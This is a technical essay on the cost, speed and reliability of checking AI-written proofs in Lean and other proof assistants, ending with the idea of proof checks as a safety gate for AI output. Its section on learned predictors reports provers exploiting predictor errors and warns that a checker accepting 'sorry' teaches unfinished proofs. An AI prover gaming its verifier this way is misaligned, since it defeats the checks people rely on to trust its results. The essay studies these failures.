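*Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) reports that checking was not a bottleneck. Each iteration used 1,000 problems with eight candidates each, or 12.5 candidates per core. EPFL had 16 per worker, so Kimina-Prover had only slightly more processors for its workload. The main difference was that its candidates took longer to write, which made it easier for Lean to keep up. Kimina-Prover started from a language model with 72 billion parameters, nine times as many as EPFL's prover has.

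Harmonic, the company behind the prover Aristotle, describes its checking service in *Running Lean at Scale*. Machines with GPUs come with a fixed number of CPUs, too few for Harmonic's needs, so it rents CPUs separately. It uses cheap machines that the cloud provider can take back at any time. If that happens during a check, the service sends the request to another machine.

Harmonic's engineers rebuilt the service twice before it worked well. The first version tied each connection to one machine, so some machines could be overloaded while others had spare capacity. The current version keeps waiting requests in one shared queue and passes each to the next free processor. During the International Mathematical Olympiad, this kept nearly 500,000 processors 95% to 100% busy. At five cents per core-hour, that many processors would cost about $25,000 an hour, though Harmonic presumably paid less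 because it used machines it could lose without notice.

Training also makes demand for checking uneven. Xin and colleagues, who built AXLE, point out that thousands of requests arrive at once when the model finishes writing a round of proofs. A company that trains several models can spread these bursts over a shared pool of processors. A team with one model and its own processors has to leave them idle while the model writes, or find other work for them.

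### Getting more checks from each processor

The simplest improvement is to load Mathlib once and keep it in memory, since loading it often takes longer than checking a short proof. Cao and colleagues saved about ten seconds per check this way. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) describes a service built for this purpose, which Kimina-Prover used in training. The server splits each script into a header, which lists the imports, and a body with the theorem and proof. It then looks for an idle Lean process that has already loaded the same header and sends it only the body. When the server needs room for a process with different imports, it discards the one unused for longest.

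Dos Santos and colleagues timed the server on 9,419 finished proofs from a public dataset. The last column multiplies the total time by the number of cores and divides by the number of proofs:

| Cores | Mathlib kept loaded | Total time | Core-seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | 42 min 40 s | 2.2 |
| 16 | yes | 21 min 48 s | 2.2 |
| 32 | yes | 11 min 33 s | 2.4 |
| 64 | yes | 7 min 56 s | 3.2 |
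| 64 | no | 15 min 28 s | 6.3 |

Keeping Mathlib loaded roughly halves the checking time. Speed increases almost in proportion to the number of cores up to 32, but going from 32 to 64 makes the server only 1.5 times faster. Dos Santos and colleagues report an average of 0.051 seconds per proof at 64 cores. This is the total time divided by the number of proofs, and each proof still occupies a core for about three seconds.

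Tests on finished proofs can badly underestimate the checking work in training. Milikic and colleagues' own pool took about 11 worker-seconds per proof on a sample from the same dataset, close to the Kimina server's time on the same machine. It took about 77 worker-seconds per proof, nearly seven times as long, on candidates from three public provers. Different machines and time limits may explain some of the gap, but model-written attempts probably also contain more slow tactics and failed searches.

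Another method is to put several candidates into one file. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that searches for proofs without training a model. The system gives each candidate for a theorem its own name, writes them all into one Lean file and compiles it once. Lean reports the line of every error, so the system can work out which candidate failed and where. If loading Mathlib takes four seconds and each candidate takes one, six separate checks take 30 seconds and a combined check takes ten. Lean still has to elaborate all six candidates, so batching saves little if Mathlib is already in memory. Batching can also delay results, because a quick candidate may have to wait for a slow one in the same file.

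Incremental checking avoids repeating work within a file. *Par for the Proof* (2026) describes a tool for shortening proofs that may test many versions of one theorem. It inserts a small server into the Lean file just before the theorem. Lean elaborates everything above that point once, then only one declaration for each new version. The tool discards whatever each version adds to Lean's records, so it can't affect the next. This should help most when the theorem comes late in a long file, but competition problems usually have little above them except the imports.

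Isabelle now has a similar service. Ren and Li (2026), in *Isabelle Pool Server*, tested it by replaying a large library in blocks of about 14 commands on a 32-core machine:

| Workers | Blocks per minute, sessions already running | Blocks per minute, including starting sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 113 |
| 32 | 3,181 | 899 |

With sessions already running, 32 workers checked 24 times as many blocks as one worker did. When each worker had to start a new session for every theory (Isabelle's term for a file), the gain was only eightfold. Starting a session took six seconds on an idle machine but typically 156 seconds when 32 workers did so at once, and startup took up 64% of the workers' time. A training run whose problems all need the same imports can avoid this delay.

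The service's best rate is 53 blocks per second, compared with about 20 whole proofs per second for the Kimina server on 64 cores. Ren and Li caution that a block and a Lean proof are different units, so the figures show only that the two services work on a similar scale.

### Tree search waits more often

A prover that writes whole proofs calls Lean once per attempt, but one that searches tactic by tactic has to wait for Lean after every step. Such a search waits at least 30 times to find a 30-step proof, even if every choice is right. A team can keep its GPUs busy by searching for proofs of many theorems at once, but then it needs enough processors to run Lean for all the searches.

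Tree search also has to go back to earlier points in a proof. Without a saved state, the proof assistant must rerun everything up to that point. In Ren and Li's tests, this typically took eight seconds near the start of a file and 91 seconds near the end, while restoring a saved state took four milliseconds. Harmonic also saves Lean's states, compresses them to about 8% of their original size and sends them with each request, so any free machine can continue the search.

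In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a compromise in which the model writes the whole remainder of a proof and Lean checks it in one go. If there is an error, the software keeps the steps before it and adds them to the search tree. The next attempt can start from any of these steps. One call to Lean can therefore add many steps to the tree.

This tree search helped only when it was very large. With 3,200 attempts per problem, it solved 55.0% of MiniF2F's test problems, almost the same as the 54.9% for independent whole proofs. With 102,400 attempts, it solved 62.7%, compared with 60.2%. For training, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used whole proofs, with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if not.

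VERITAS also builds its tree from longer attempts. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it solved 212 of the 244 test problems in MiniF2F and averaged 4.2 batched calls to Lean per theorem. An agent that proposed one tactic at a time solved 209 and averaged 6.8 calls. The difference of three problems is within the noise, but the tactic-by-tactic agent took nearly twice as long on the theorems that needed a search.

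### Predicting Lean's verdict

Milikic and colleagues also tried replacing some of the checks with predictions. They had Lean check 4.84 million programs and trained language models to predict the results. Their best practical predictor has two stages. The first model labels a candidate "true" or "false". If the label is "true", a second model predicts the goals and error messages that Lean would produce. The predictor accepts the candidate only if neither model predicts a fault.

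On 68,932 candidates from public provers, the predictor agreed with Lean 87.8% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "invalid". The predictor handled about 3.5 candidates per second on one H100, 4.2 times as many as the 64-worker Lean pool.

In training, the predictor and Lean started on each batch together. The predictor finished after about 90 seconds, when Lean had returned results for 43% of the candidates. The training software kept those results, used predictions for the rest and cancelled the unfinished checks. The next table compares this hybrid method with the alternatives after about 170 steps, using all 488 problems in MiniF2F:

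| Source of rewards | Time per step | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 1,050 s | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean and predictions | 720 s | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 720 s | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Predictions only | not reported | 59.0% | 70.7% |

The hybrid method shortened each step by 31% with almost no loss in the final success rate, and a second run gave similar results. A shorter time limit saved as much time but produced a weaker prover, apparently in part because correct proofs that were slow to check earned no reward.

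The saving does not include the compute used to build the predictor. Training its two models took 728 GPU-hours, and using it saves about 0.73 GPU-hours per step, so it has to be used for roughly 1,000 steps, or six training runs of this length, before it saves any GPU time overall. Lean also had to check the millions of programs that the predictor learned from.

A prover can also learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. In the hybrid run, the predictor accepted 17.8% of the invalid candidates at step 25 and 28.9% by step 250. A much smaller predictor accepted 99.6% by step 250. After 170 steps, the prover trained with it solved 48.4% of the problems in one attempt, fewer than before training. A poorly designed exact checker carries the same risk. Xin and colleagues warn that if a checker accepts `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, the model will learn to leave proofs unfinished.

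It is safe to use predictions to decide which candidates Lean checks first, because a wrong prediction then only wastes time. Milikic and colleagues tested this on groups of about 27 ProofNet candidates that contained at least one valid proof. When Lean checked only the most promising candidate in each group, it found a valid proof in 57% of the groups, compared with 48% for a random choice. With eight checks per group, the advantage shrank to two percentage points.

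Predictions can't replace the final check, and Milikic and colleagues used Lean to verify every proof counted in their results. On the public provers' candidates, the predictor accepted 97% of the valid proofs and, by calculation from the published figures, about 19% of the invalid ones. If a filter with those error rates screened submissions of which only one in a hundred was valid, about 95% of the submissions it accepted would be invalid. The predictor also isn't given the assigned theorem separately from the proof, so it can't detect a correct proof of the wrong statement.

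## What becomes of proofs that are too slow to check?

Lean stops checking a proof that takes too long, even if the proof is correct. In the largest audit so far, a prover lost about 3% of its valid proofs to a 60-second limit. A time limit can't cause a false proof to be accepted, but it can make the result depend on the machine's speed or load.

### Lean's limits

Lean has several limits of its own, and the systems that run Lean usually add another:

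| Limit | Default | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats per command | 200,000 | Small memory allocations, in thousands |
| Heartbeats per instance search | 20,000 | The same, within one typeclass search |
| Size of an instance | 128 | How large a solution a typeclass search may build |
| Recursion depth | 512 | Unfinished calls nested inside one another |
| Wall-clock timeout | none in Lean | Seconds, set by the surrounding system |

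Dorais (2021), in *Heartbeats*, asked Lean's developers what a heartbeat was. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, replied that it is a thousand small memory allocations, so the default limit allows 200 million allocations. Lean allocates memory whenever it builds a new piece of an expression, which makes the count a rough measure of work. A slow laptop and a fast server make nearly the same number of allocations for the same script, so if both use the same version of Lean and Mathlib, the script should pass on both or fail on both.

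The count starts again with each command, such as a theorem or a definition, so splitting a long proof into lemmas gives each lemma its own allowance. Even expert users run into this limit. In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao dealt with it by raising the limit to 400,000 and dividing a project into many files.

Lean limits recursion depth to prevent crashes. Each unfinished call takes up stack memory, and a program that runs out of stack stops without a useful message. The default limit, 512 as of 2025, normally produces an error message before the stack runs out. Grosser (2024), in *maxRecDepth on simp [reduceOfInt]*, describes a single `simp` call on 1,023-bit numbers that failed at the default and worked at 1,600. Raising the limit doesn't enlarge the stack, so a very high setting can still lead to a crash.

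Heartbeats are a poor measure of memory use. De Moura pointed out that a loop can repeatedly allocate and free memory, using many heartbeats but little memory, while a few large arrays use a lot of memory and hardly any heartbeats. Heartbeats can also understate running time, because a calculation that rarely allocates memory can run for hours and use few of them.

Most systems therefore also set a limit in seconds. Milikic and colleagues allowed 800,000 heartbeats and 180 seconds for their benchmark. Moalla and colleagues set h1's limits at 600 seconds for a test snippet and 1,200 seconds for its working file.

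### How a correct proof becomes slow

This theorem says that P implies itself, with two extra assumptions that the proof doesn't need:

```lean
example (P : Prop) [Decidable P] : P → P → P → P := by
  apply Decidable.byContradiction
  intro h
  exact h (fun p _ _ => p)
```

The proof is correct but roundabout. It proceeds by contradiction, using a lemma that applies only to "decidable" statements, those for which Lean has a procedure to determine whether they are true. Lean has such a procedure for P, but must use instance search to construct one for the whole chain.

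Ted Hwa counted the answers this search produced in 2024 as the chain grew:

| Arrows in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, default size limit | 3 | 9 | 21 | 45 | 93 | 95 | 97 |

The first five numbers follow the formula 3(2^n − 1), so each extra arrow roughly doubles the work. At that rate, a chain of 20 arrows would produce more than three million answers. Growth slows after five arrows only because the search reaches the size limit of 128. When Hwa doubled the limit, six arrows gave 189 answers, which matches the formula.

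None of this work is necessary, because the single line `exact fun p _ _ => p` proves the same theorem without any instance search. While the chain is short, Lean accepts both proofs, so a prover that writes the roundabout version gets no warning.

The size limit keeps the search small but can also slow it down. In 2023 Tomas Skrivan asked Lean to find the addition operation for lists of numbers of a fixed length. The search took about 4 milliseconds for ten numbers and 450 for eleven. With eleven, it hit the size limit on the right path, abandoned that path and eventually found an answer by another route. Lean's *Instance Synthesis* explains that the search never retries a failed branch, so a path cut off by the limit is lost. Lean gave no warning, and raising the limit solved the problem.

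A higher limit doesn't always help, though. In 2025, Eric Wieser found a search that failed at the default size limit of 128 but succeeded at 127 and 130.

Lean can also reach its heartbeat limit while unfolding definitions. In *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, Robert (2025) describes working on a Lean model of a processor when `simp` timed out in `whnf`, the routine that unfolds an expression until its outermost form is visible. The error message gave the limit as 200,000 heartbeats, although Robert had set it to a million on the command line and a billion in the file.

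A timeout inside a tactic can go unnoticed. With the command `try simp`, Lean simplifies the goal if it can and otherwise carries on. In older versions, Lean could treat a `simp` call that ran out of heartbeats as an ordinary failure and continue with the next step. According to Lean's release notes, `try` no longer hides these errors.

### How many good proofs do limits reject?

Milikic and colleagues rechecked the proofs that had timed out in a sample from their prover's training. Of 24,576 attempts, 870 had reached the 60-second limit. With 600 seconds each, Lean finished checking 797 of them:

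| Result with 600 seconds | Proofs |
|---|---|
| Valid | 463 |
| Invalid | 334 |
| Still unfinished | 73 |

Of the timed-out attempts that Lean could resolve, 58.1% were valid proofs, only slightly below the 63.9% among attempts that finished within 60 seconds. A slow check is therefore weak evidence that a proof is wrong.

About 15,000 attempts passed within 60 seconds, so the limit rejected only about 3.0% of all valid proofs, or 3.4% if every proof whose check did not finish was valid.

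Whether those proofs are worth recovering depends on what it costs to replace them. If each recheck used one core for the full 600 seconds, all 870 would take 145 core-hours. At five cents per core-hour, that is $7.25, or 1.6 cents per recovered proof. In this training run, writing and checking a new candidate cost about half a cent, so recovering old ones made little financial sense. But at EUREKA's average price of 17 cents per proof, a longer check would cost much less than a replacement.

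A time limit also affects what a prover learns. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained a prover with seven billion parameters under limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit gave much worse results than the other three, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer and earned no reward. Fifteen seconds gave the best overall balance, and 10 or 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30.

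Kim and Yun suggest that a tight limit discards overly complicated proofs and so pushes the model towards short, standard ones. Their model writes proofs without reasoning in words, and they note that its longer outputs are slower to check and more likely to contain errors.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The model's average response length stayed stable during the main training runs, which used the 15-second limit. If the limit favoured shorter proofs, the effect was too small to change the average. The scores also vary by up to about a percentage point between repeated evaluations, so a small advantage of the 15-second limit over the 30-second limit could be chance.

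In the training runs at EPFL, by contrast, a 13-second limit produced a weaker prover than a 60-second one. The two results are compatible if the provers write different kinds of proofs. Kim and Yun capped responses at 1,024 tokens, while Milikic and colleagues allowed up to 30,720, including reasoning. Longer proofs need more time to check, and 64 Lean processes running at once may slow one another down.

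The effect of a time limit also depends on whether it includes the time to load Mathlib. Kim and Yun used an interactive Lean session, which can keep Mathlib loaded. In the AXLE tests, a 5-second limit that included loading would have rejected more than half of the proofs, nearly all of them correct.

Timeouts can also stop a search before it produces a proof, as they did in all of h1's attempts at Erdős 125. Moalla and colleagues attribute this to h1's interface with Lean. The average success rate of h1 was 68.75% on all six Erdős problems, but 82.5% without this one. Even with more time, h1 might not have solved it. The simplest version of AlphaProof Nexus, which works much like h1, had only a 10% success rate on this problem with ten attempts.

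h1's response to a timeout depends on when it happens. If an edit to the proof makes Lean time out, h1 restarts Lean, restores the previous version of the file and tells the model that it has undone the edit. If a test snippet times out, the model gets a warning and can try something else, but a second failure in a row interrupts the run. A run can resume from its saved state, but if the same Lean failure recurs in three consecutive runs, h1 counts the problem as unsolved.

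### Timeouts in a gate

The main benefit of a time limit for a gate is that it makes the cost of checking predictable. With a limit of 100 seconds on one core, each check costs at most 0.14 cents, so a million submissions cost at most about $1,400. Without a limit, one badly written or malicious proof could occupy a processor indefinitely.

The time limit doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as the gate rejects any proof whose check doesn't finish. Software that looks only for error messages could wrongly accept such a proof, because a check that stops early may not have produced any. A timeout also isn't evidence that the theorem is false. Milikic and colleagues excluded timeouts from their benchmark rather than labeling them invalid.

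Rejecting slow proofs means the prover has to write proofs that are quick to check. It can split a theorem into lemmas, replace a heavy tactic with the result of its search, or look for another argument. h1 already rejects a proof if validation times out at the final check, then returns the reason to the model and gives it another round to revise the file. The extra work falls on the prover's owner, who can avoid some rejections by running the gate's check before submitting.

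That only works if the owner can predict the verdict, which is hard when the time limit is set in seconds. In the AXLE tests, the median check time rose from about one second to nearly five when the machine handled 16 proofs at once. With a three-second limit, a typical proof would pass on the quiet machine and fail on the busy one. Two parties could then reach different verdicts on the same correct proof without either making a mistake.

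A heartbeat limit largely avoids this problem but is easy to evade. A proof file can raise its own limit, or turn it off by setting it to zero, as the sample training problem in Kim and Yun does. Mathlib's style rules discourage changing the limit for a whole file, but when Nick_adfor (2025) asked about the resulting message in *What happened to `set_option maxHeartbeats` in v4.25.0?*, Wieser replied that it was only a warning and could be ignored. A gate would have to reject files that change the setting, or enforce a limit from outside the file.

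Even an unchanged heartbeat limit doesn't cap the total computation, because the count restarts with every command. A file with 1,000 lemmas can use 1,000 times the allowance. A gate therefore also needs limits on total time and memory. If the time limit is well above what the heartbeat limit normally permits, it will rarely determine whether a legitimate proof passes.

Another option is to limit the number of processor instructions, which the Lean Kernel Arena already counts to compare checkers. This would also stop calculations that allocate no memory, and the count should depend much less on how busy the machine is.

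The check must also use a fixed version of Lean. Milikic and colleagues checked 23,092 candidate proofs with two versions and got the same verdict for 98.9%. Of the 259 verdicts that changed, 247 went from valid to invalid in the newer version. These changes may not all involve time limits, but using the wrong version could lose about as many proofs as a fairly strict timeout.

The correct proofs that a time limit rejects tend to be long, or to depend on heavy automation or computation inside the kernel. A gate that screens software would probably reject correct proofs most often for complicated programs, and those proofs are also expensive to replace. At five cents per core-hour, Aleph Prover's $74 per problem would pay for about two months of checking on one core. Whoever runs the gate has little reason to wait that long, since someone else pays for a new search. The operator could resolve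 this by setting a short limit for every submission and offering a longer check to any prover's owner willing to pay for it.

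## Do other proof assistants check faster than Lean?

Metamath checks much faster than Lean. In 2019, the Metamath Zero checker verified Metamath's main library of over 34,000 proofs in a fifth of a second, while Lean's official kernel takes about half an hour to recheck Mathlib. Mathlib's exported proofs take up about 170 times as much space as Metamath's, which explains much of the difference. The fastest Lean checker eliminates most of the remaining difference. HOL Light, Isabelle and Rocq are harder to rank because few people have timed the same mathematics in two systems.

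### What each system stores

Proof assistants differ in how much of a proof they keep and how much they leave for the checker to work out:

| System | What it stores | What a check involves |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath | Every step, with the expressions to substitute | Substituting and comparing symbols |
| HOL Light | The script | Running the script again, including its tactics |
| Isabelle | The script, and proof terms on request | Running the script, or checking the recorded terms |
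| Rocq and Lean | The script and the proof term | Checking the term, with computation where needed |

In HOL Light, only a small set of trusted functions can create a theorem. A tactic can search in any way, but it has to call these functions to produce a theorem. HOL Light then normally discards the proof steps, which saves memory, but anyone who wants to recheck the theorem has to repeat the search. The hol2dk tool records the steps instead. According to its page, *package hol2dk*, recording increased the time for HOL Light's core library from 74 seconds to 104 and produced 3 GB of data.

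Isabelle also discards its steps unless the user asks for proof terms. Blanqui announced an export of Isabelle's main library and reported that generating the terms took 47 minutes on a laptop. *Making Isabelle Content Accessible in Knowledge Representation Formats* (2020) warns that a single proof, if written out naively, could be too large to fit in a typical checker's memory.

### 2 + 2 = 4 in Metamath and in Lean

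Metamath's main library, set.mm, derives mathematics from the axioms of set theory. Its proof of 2 + 2 = 4 has ten steps:

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 = 1 + 1 | Definition of 2 |
| 2 | 2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) | Step 1 |
| 3 | 4 = 3 + 1 | Definition of 4 |
| 4 | 3 = 2 + 1 | Definition of 3 |
| 5 | 3 + 1 = (2 + 1) + 1 | Step 4 |
| 6 | 2 is a complex number | Earlier theorem |
| 7 | 1 is a complex number | Axiom |
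| 8 | (2 + 1) + 1 = 2 + (1 + 1) | Associative law, with steps 6 and 7 |
| 9 | 4 = 2 + (1 + 1) | Steps 3, 5 and 8 |
| 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Steps 2 and 9 |

The last step uses the lemma that if A = B and C = B, then A = C. The stored proof supplies 2 + 2 for A, 2 + (1 + 1) for B and 4 for C. The checker substitutes these expressions and confirms that the lemma's two conditions match steps 2 and 9. It does no arithmetic and doesn't have to search for a lemma. The table leaves out the steps in the stored proof that show each expression is well formed.

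The Lean version is one line:

```lean
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The proof is a single step because the kernel does the addition. As *Lean4Lean* explains, the kernel has built-in routines for operations such as multiplication, so the product of two 100-digit numbers also has a one-step proof, which takes almost no time to check. A Metamath proof by long multiplication would need 10,000 single-digit products, plus the additions.

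The two theorems differ slightly because set.mm's is about complex numbers and Lean's is about natural numbers. `rfl` doesn't work for Mathlib's real or complex numbers, so a tactic such as `norm_num` has to build a longer proof term.

### Timing whole libraries

The next table compares full checks of several libraries. The Metamath Zero result comes from *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019), and the result for metamath-knife, another Metamath checker, comes from *checkmm.cpp* (Bartlett, 2025). *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (Blanqui and Gontard, 2026) reports the measured times for HOL Light and Rocq. The Mathlib times are estimates from the Lean Kernel Arena.

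| Library | Size of library | Proofs on disk | Checker | Time | Year and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| set.mm | over 34,000 proofs | 34 MB | Metamath Zero | 0.195 s | 2019, one thread, 3.9 GHz Core i7 |
| set.mm | larger than in 2019 | not reported | metamath-knife | 0.64 s | 2025, not reported |
| HOL Light core | 2,834 named theorems | 3 GB if recorded | HOL Light | 70 s | 2026, Core i9-13950HX |
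| HOL Light Multivariate | over 20,000 theorems | 135 GB if recorded | HOL Light, while recording | 2.5 h | 2026, same |
| Isabelle's HOL library | about 123,000 lines | 4.5 GB | kocheck, 7 threads | 3 min | Isabelle2021-1, laptop |
| HOL Light core, translated | as above | 1 GB | Rocq | 10 min | 2026, Core i9-13950HX |
| Multivariate, translated | as above | 91 GB | Rocq | 21 h | 2026, same |
| Mathlib | about 2.5 million lines | 5.9 GB | Official kernel | 34 min | 2026, from instruction counts |
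| Mathlib | same | same | nano-lean | 63 s | 2026, same |

The Rocq rows cover translated HOL Light libraries because timings are hard to find for Mathematical Components, a large library written for Rocq itself.

Nano-lean takes about 320 times as long to check Mathlib as Metamath Zero takes to check set.mm, but the Mathlib file is about 170 times as large, so nano-lean is about half as fast per megabyte. The official kernel takes about 60 times as long per megabyte as Metamath Zero. These ratios are rough because they use the size of set.mm's text, 34 MB, and Carneiro first converted that text to a binary format that is quicker to check.

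The 0.195 seconds also exclude the time taken to produce that binary file. Carneiro compares the result with libraries in Isabelle, Coq and Lean that took over an hour to compile, which is four to five orders of magnitude longer, but calls the comparison unfair. Compiling those libraries includes running their tactics. In a smaller test with about 1,000 theorems of arithmetic, compiling the source took 306 milliseconds and checking the result took 2 milliseconds. Producing the explicit proof thus took about 150 times as long as checking it. Elaboration similarly takes most of the time in Lean.

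A checker's speed also depends heavily on how well it is programmed. In Bartlett's tests of six Metamath checkers, a Python program took 19.7 seconds, about 30 times as long as metamath-knife. The range among Lean's checkers is similar. *Question about verifier speed* (Bruder, 2025) describes a developer's checker that needed about 30 seconds for set.mm. Carneiro suggested looking at memory management, such as the time spent creating many small strings. The developer instead divided the work among several threads, which brought the time below four seconds.

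Isabelle shows the same effect. Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021), in *Isabelle's Metalogic*, proved a checker for its proof terms correct, but the checker took 26 minutes to check about 12% of the Main library. It repeatedly searched long lists of definitions and rechecked identical expressions. Kocheck, which is not verified, later checked the whole exported HOL library in three minutes.

None of these tests controls for what the libraries contain. In *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, Eberl calls comparing such collections "apples and oranges", but estimates that the Archive, Isabelle's collection of contributed proofs, has two to three times as many lines as Mathlib. The Archive had 5.3 million lines in 2025. On a list of 100 theorems, Isabelle users had proved 92, HOL Light users 89, Lean users 82 and Rocq users 79. The version of set.mm that Carneiro checked in 2019 included 71. By this measure,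 Mathlib is far from thousands of times larger than set.mm, but some of the proofs are not in the main libraries, and the list is a poor guide to how much advanced mathematics they contain.

Differences in hardware also make the comparison uncertain. *Growing Mathlib* reports that Mathlib's maintainers mostly count processor instructions. Doing the same for every system would make their speeds easier to compare, but the libraries would still differ.

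### Explicit steps or computation

Carneiro designed Metamath Zero around two principles, "avoid search" and "don't repeat yourself". The proof file identifies each theorem by its position in a table, so the checker can find it with a single memory access. The checker builds each expression only once, and the file points to that copy wherever the expression appears again. The checker can then test whether two expressions are identical by comparing their memory addresses, however long the expressions are. The checker needed less than a megabyte of working memory for set.mm.

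Checking time is almost proportional to the length of the proof, unless the proof repeatedly uses a theorem with an enormous statement, which the checker has to read each time. In the worst case, doubling the length of the file could quadruple the checking time, but Carneiro had to contrive an example of this.

Specially crafted code can make Lean's equality check run forever. Carneiro's checker lean4lean therefore stops after 1,000 nested calls, a limit that was enough to check all of Mathlib in 2024.

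Proofs that rely on computation can still be the better choice, because a fully explicit proof has to include every step of a calculation. If the calculation takes a billion steps, someone has to store and send all of them. The advantage of an explicit proof is that the recipient can estimate from the file's size how long the check will take.

Explicit proofs can be small. Set.mm has about one kilobyte of text per proof, whereas the HOL Light recording has about a megabyte per named theorem. Recording the core library produced 8.5 million steps, or about 3,000 per named theorem, and 29% of them only prove that something equals itself. HOL Light's logic has very small steps, and even renaming a variable inside a formula takes explicit ones. Its tactics also generate steps automatically, without optimizing for a short proof. People writing Metamath proofs work with individual steps and can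 replace a long series of them with a lemma.

*Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) describes a fast checker for explicit Metamath Zero proofs. It can run in a web browser, so a person who receives a proof could check it without installing a proof assistant.

### Moving proofs between systems

OpenTheory and Dedukti help people move proofs between systems. OpenTheory is a common format for HOL Light and its relatives, and Dedukti is a small language designed to express the logics of many proof assistants. Translators to Dedukti exist for HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. A Lean export file instead keeps Lean's own logic and is mainly for independent Lean checkers.

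Translating proofs from one system to another can make them larger. *A Qualitative Analysis of Kernel Extension for Higher Order Proof Checking* (2024) converted HOL Light's standard library from OpenTheory to Dedukti, which increased its compressed size from 5.4 MB to 16.1 MB. Checking took 31 seconds. *Translating HOL to Dedukti* (2015) found that Dedukti took about four times as long as OpenTheory, which needed about five seconds.

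A larger kernel can reduce the growth, but users then have to trust more code. When the 2024 study used HOLALA, a version of HOL Light with an extended kernel, the Dedukti files shrank by 35% and checking time fell by 38%.

In Blanqui and Gontard's work, most of the growth came from recording HOL Light's steps, before any translation. The translated files were smaller than the recordings, down from 3 GB to 1 GB for the core library and from 135 GB to 91 GB for Multivariate. Wiedijk had argued in *Encoding the HOL Light logic in Coq* that the size of a translated proof is proportional to the time HOL Light takes to run the original. The new figures fit this well. The core library produced about 14 MB of Rocq files per second of HOL Light's time, and Multivariate about 10 MB, although the Multivariate time includes recording.

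Rocq took more than eight times as long as HOL Light to check each library, even though Blanqui and Gontard ran many Rocq checks in parallel. Rocq's ability to compute helps little when the proof already spells out nearly every step. An earlier attempt to check Multivariate in Rocq had failed. Blanqui and Gontard made it work by splitting large proofs into several files and letting each proof load only the statements of earlier theorems.

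A translated theorem may also be about the wrong objects. HOL Light and Rocq define the real numbers differently, so a direct translation produces a theorem about a copy of HOL Light's numbers, which Rocq users don't work with. To avoid this, Blanqui and Gontard had to prove that Rocq's own real numbers satisfy the equations that define HOL Light's. To prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in Lean using set.mm's number theory, Carneiro similarly had to show that the two systems' natural numbers correspond.

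An independent check may also miss inconsistent definitions. In reply to Blanqui's announcement, Dominique Unruh pointed out that Isabelle adds definitions as axioms outside its kernel. If an export also treats them as axioms, an external checker accepts them without confirming that they are consistent.

Converting Lean proofs to a format like Metamath Zero's could in principle make the final check faster and more predictable. But the converted file would have to include every step of the computations that Lean's kernel now does, and for proofs by reflection it could be enormous.

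### Why AI provers still use Lean

A faster kernel would barely reduce the cost of a search, because most of the money is spent on the language model and Lean spends most of its own time on elaboration.

Writing explicit steps would make the search for proofs take more compute. Metamath contrasts its proofs with those that use commands such as `simp`, `auto` or `blast`, which make the computer rediscover the missing steps. Leaving out those commands speeds up checking, but a language model would then have to write the steps itself. At ten tokens per step, the 3,000 recorded steps behind an average HOL Light theorem would take 30,000 tokens, whereas the script that generates them may be only a few lines long.

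HOL Light, Isabelle and Rocq also have powerful tactics, so automation alone doesn't explain the preference for Lean. Lean doesn't always respond faster, either. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, Bernstein (2025) proved the same theorems in Lean and HOL Light. On a 128-core server, Lean often took several seconds to respond, and sometimes ten. The version of Lean Bernstein used started again from the beginning of a proof after every change. Bernstein split 20 lemmas out of the longest proof to keep Lean responsive, compared with four in HOL Light. The Lean work took 15 days and the HOL Light work 12, though Bernstein had more experience with HOL Light.

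Mathlib's organisation is probably more important. Its contributors maintain it as a single library, so a prover can combine results from different fields. Isabelle's Archive is larger, but Eberl notes that most entries are not used by any other. The Rocq packages together are larger still, but they duplicate one another's work and are not all compatible.

Existing AI work in Lean also gives new teams a reason to choose it. They can train on Mathlib and on proofs published by other AI provers, compare their results on the same benchmarks, and use services such as AXLE and the Kimina Lean Server. A team that chose Metamath would save seconds on final checks but would have to rebuild much of this itself.

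## What does a check cost that can serve as a gate?

A check strict enough to serve as a gate costs a little under one cent per submission. In a test on 1,000 real submissions, only one in 17 passed, so the check cost about 15 cents per accepted proof. That is nearly as much as finding a proof with EUREKA costs. Running a cheaper check first would bring the cost per accepted proof below two cents. None of these figures includes the work of writing a correct specification, which can cost far more.

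### The argument for a gate, and the main objection

The idea is older than AI provers. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula proposed that anyone who supplies a program should attach a proof that it obeys a safety policy, such as a limit on which parts of memory it may read. The recipient sets the policy and checks the proof before running the program, and doesn't need to trust the supplier or know how the supplier found the proof. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the check fails, or the proof still fits and the altered program also obeys the policy.

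Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro applied this idea to advanced AI in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argue that people could safely use the work of an AI far more capable than themselves if the AI had to prove that its output met their requirements. Nobody would have to understand the AI or its proof, because a simple, trusted program can check the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such a guarantee needs: a model of the world in which the AI acts, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification in that model.

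Kripner and Straka give a more everyday reason. They expect AI to produce code and proofs faster than people can review them, and formal checks can filter out the wrong ones automatically.

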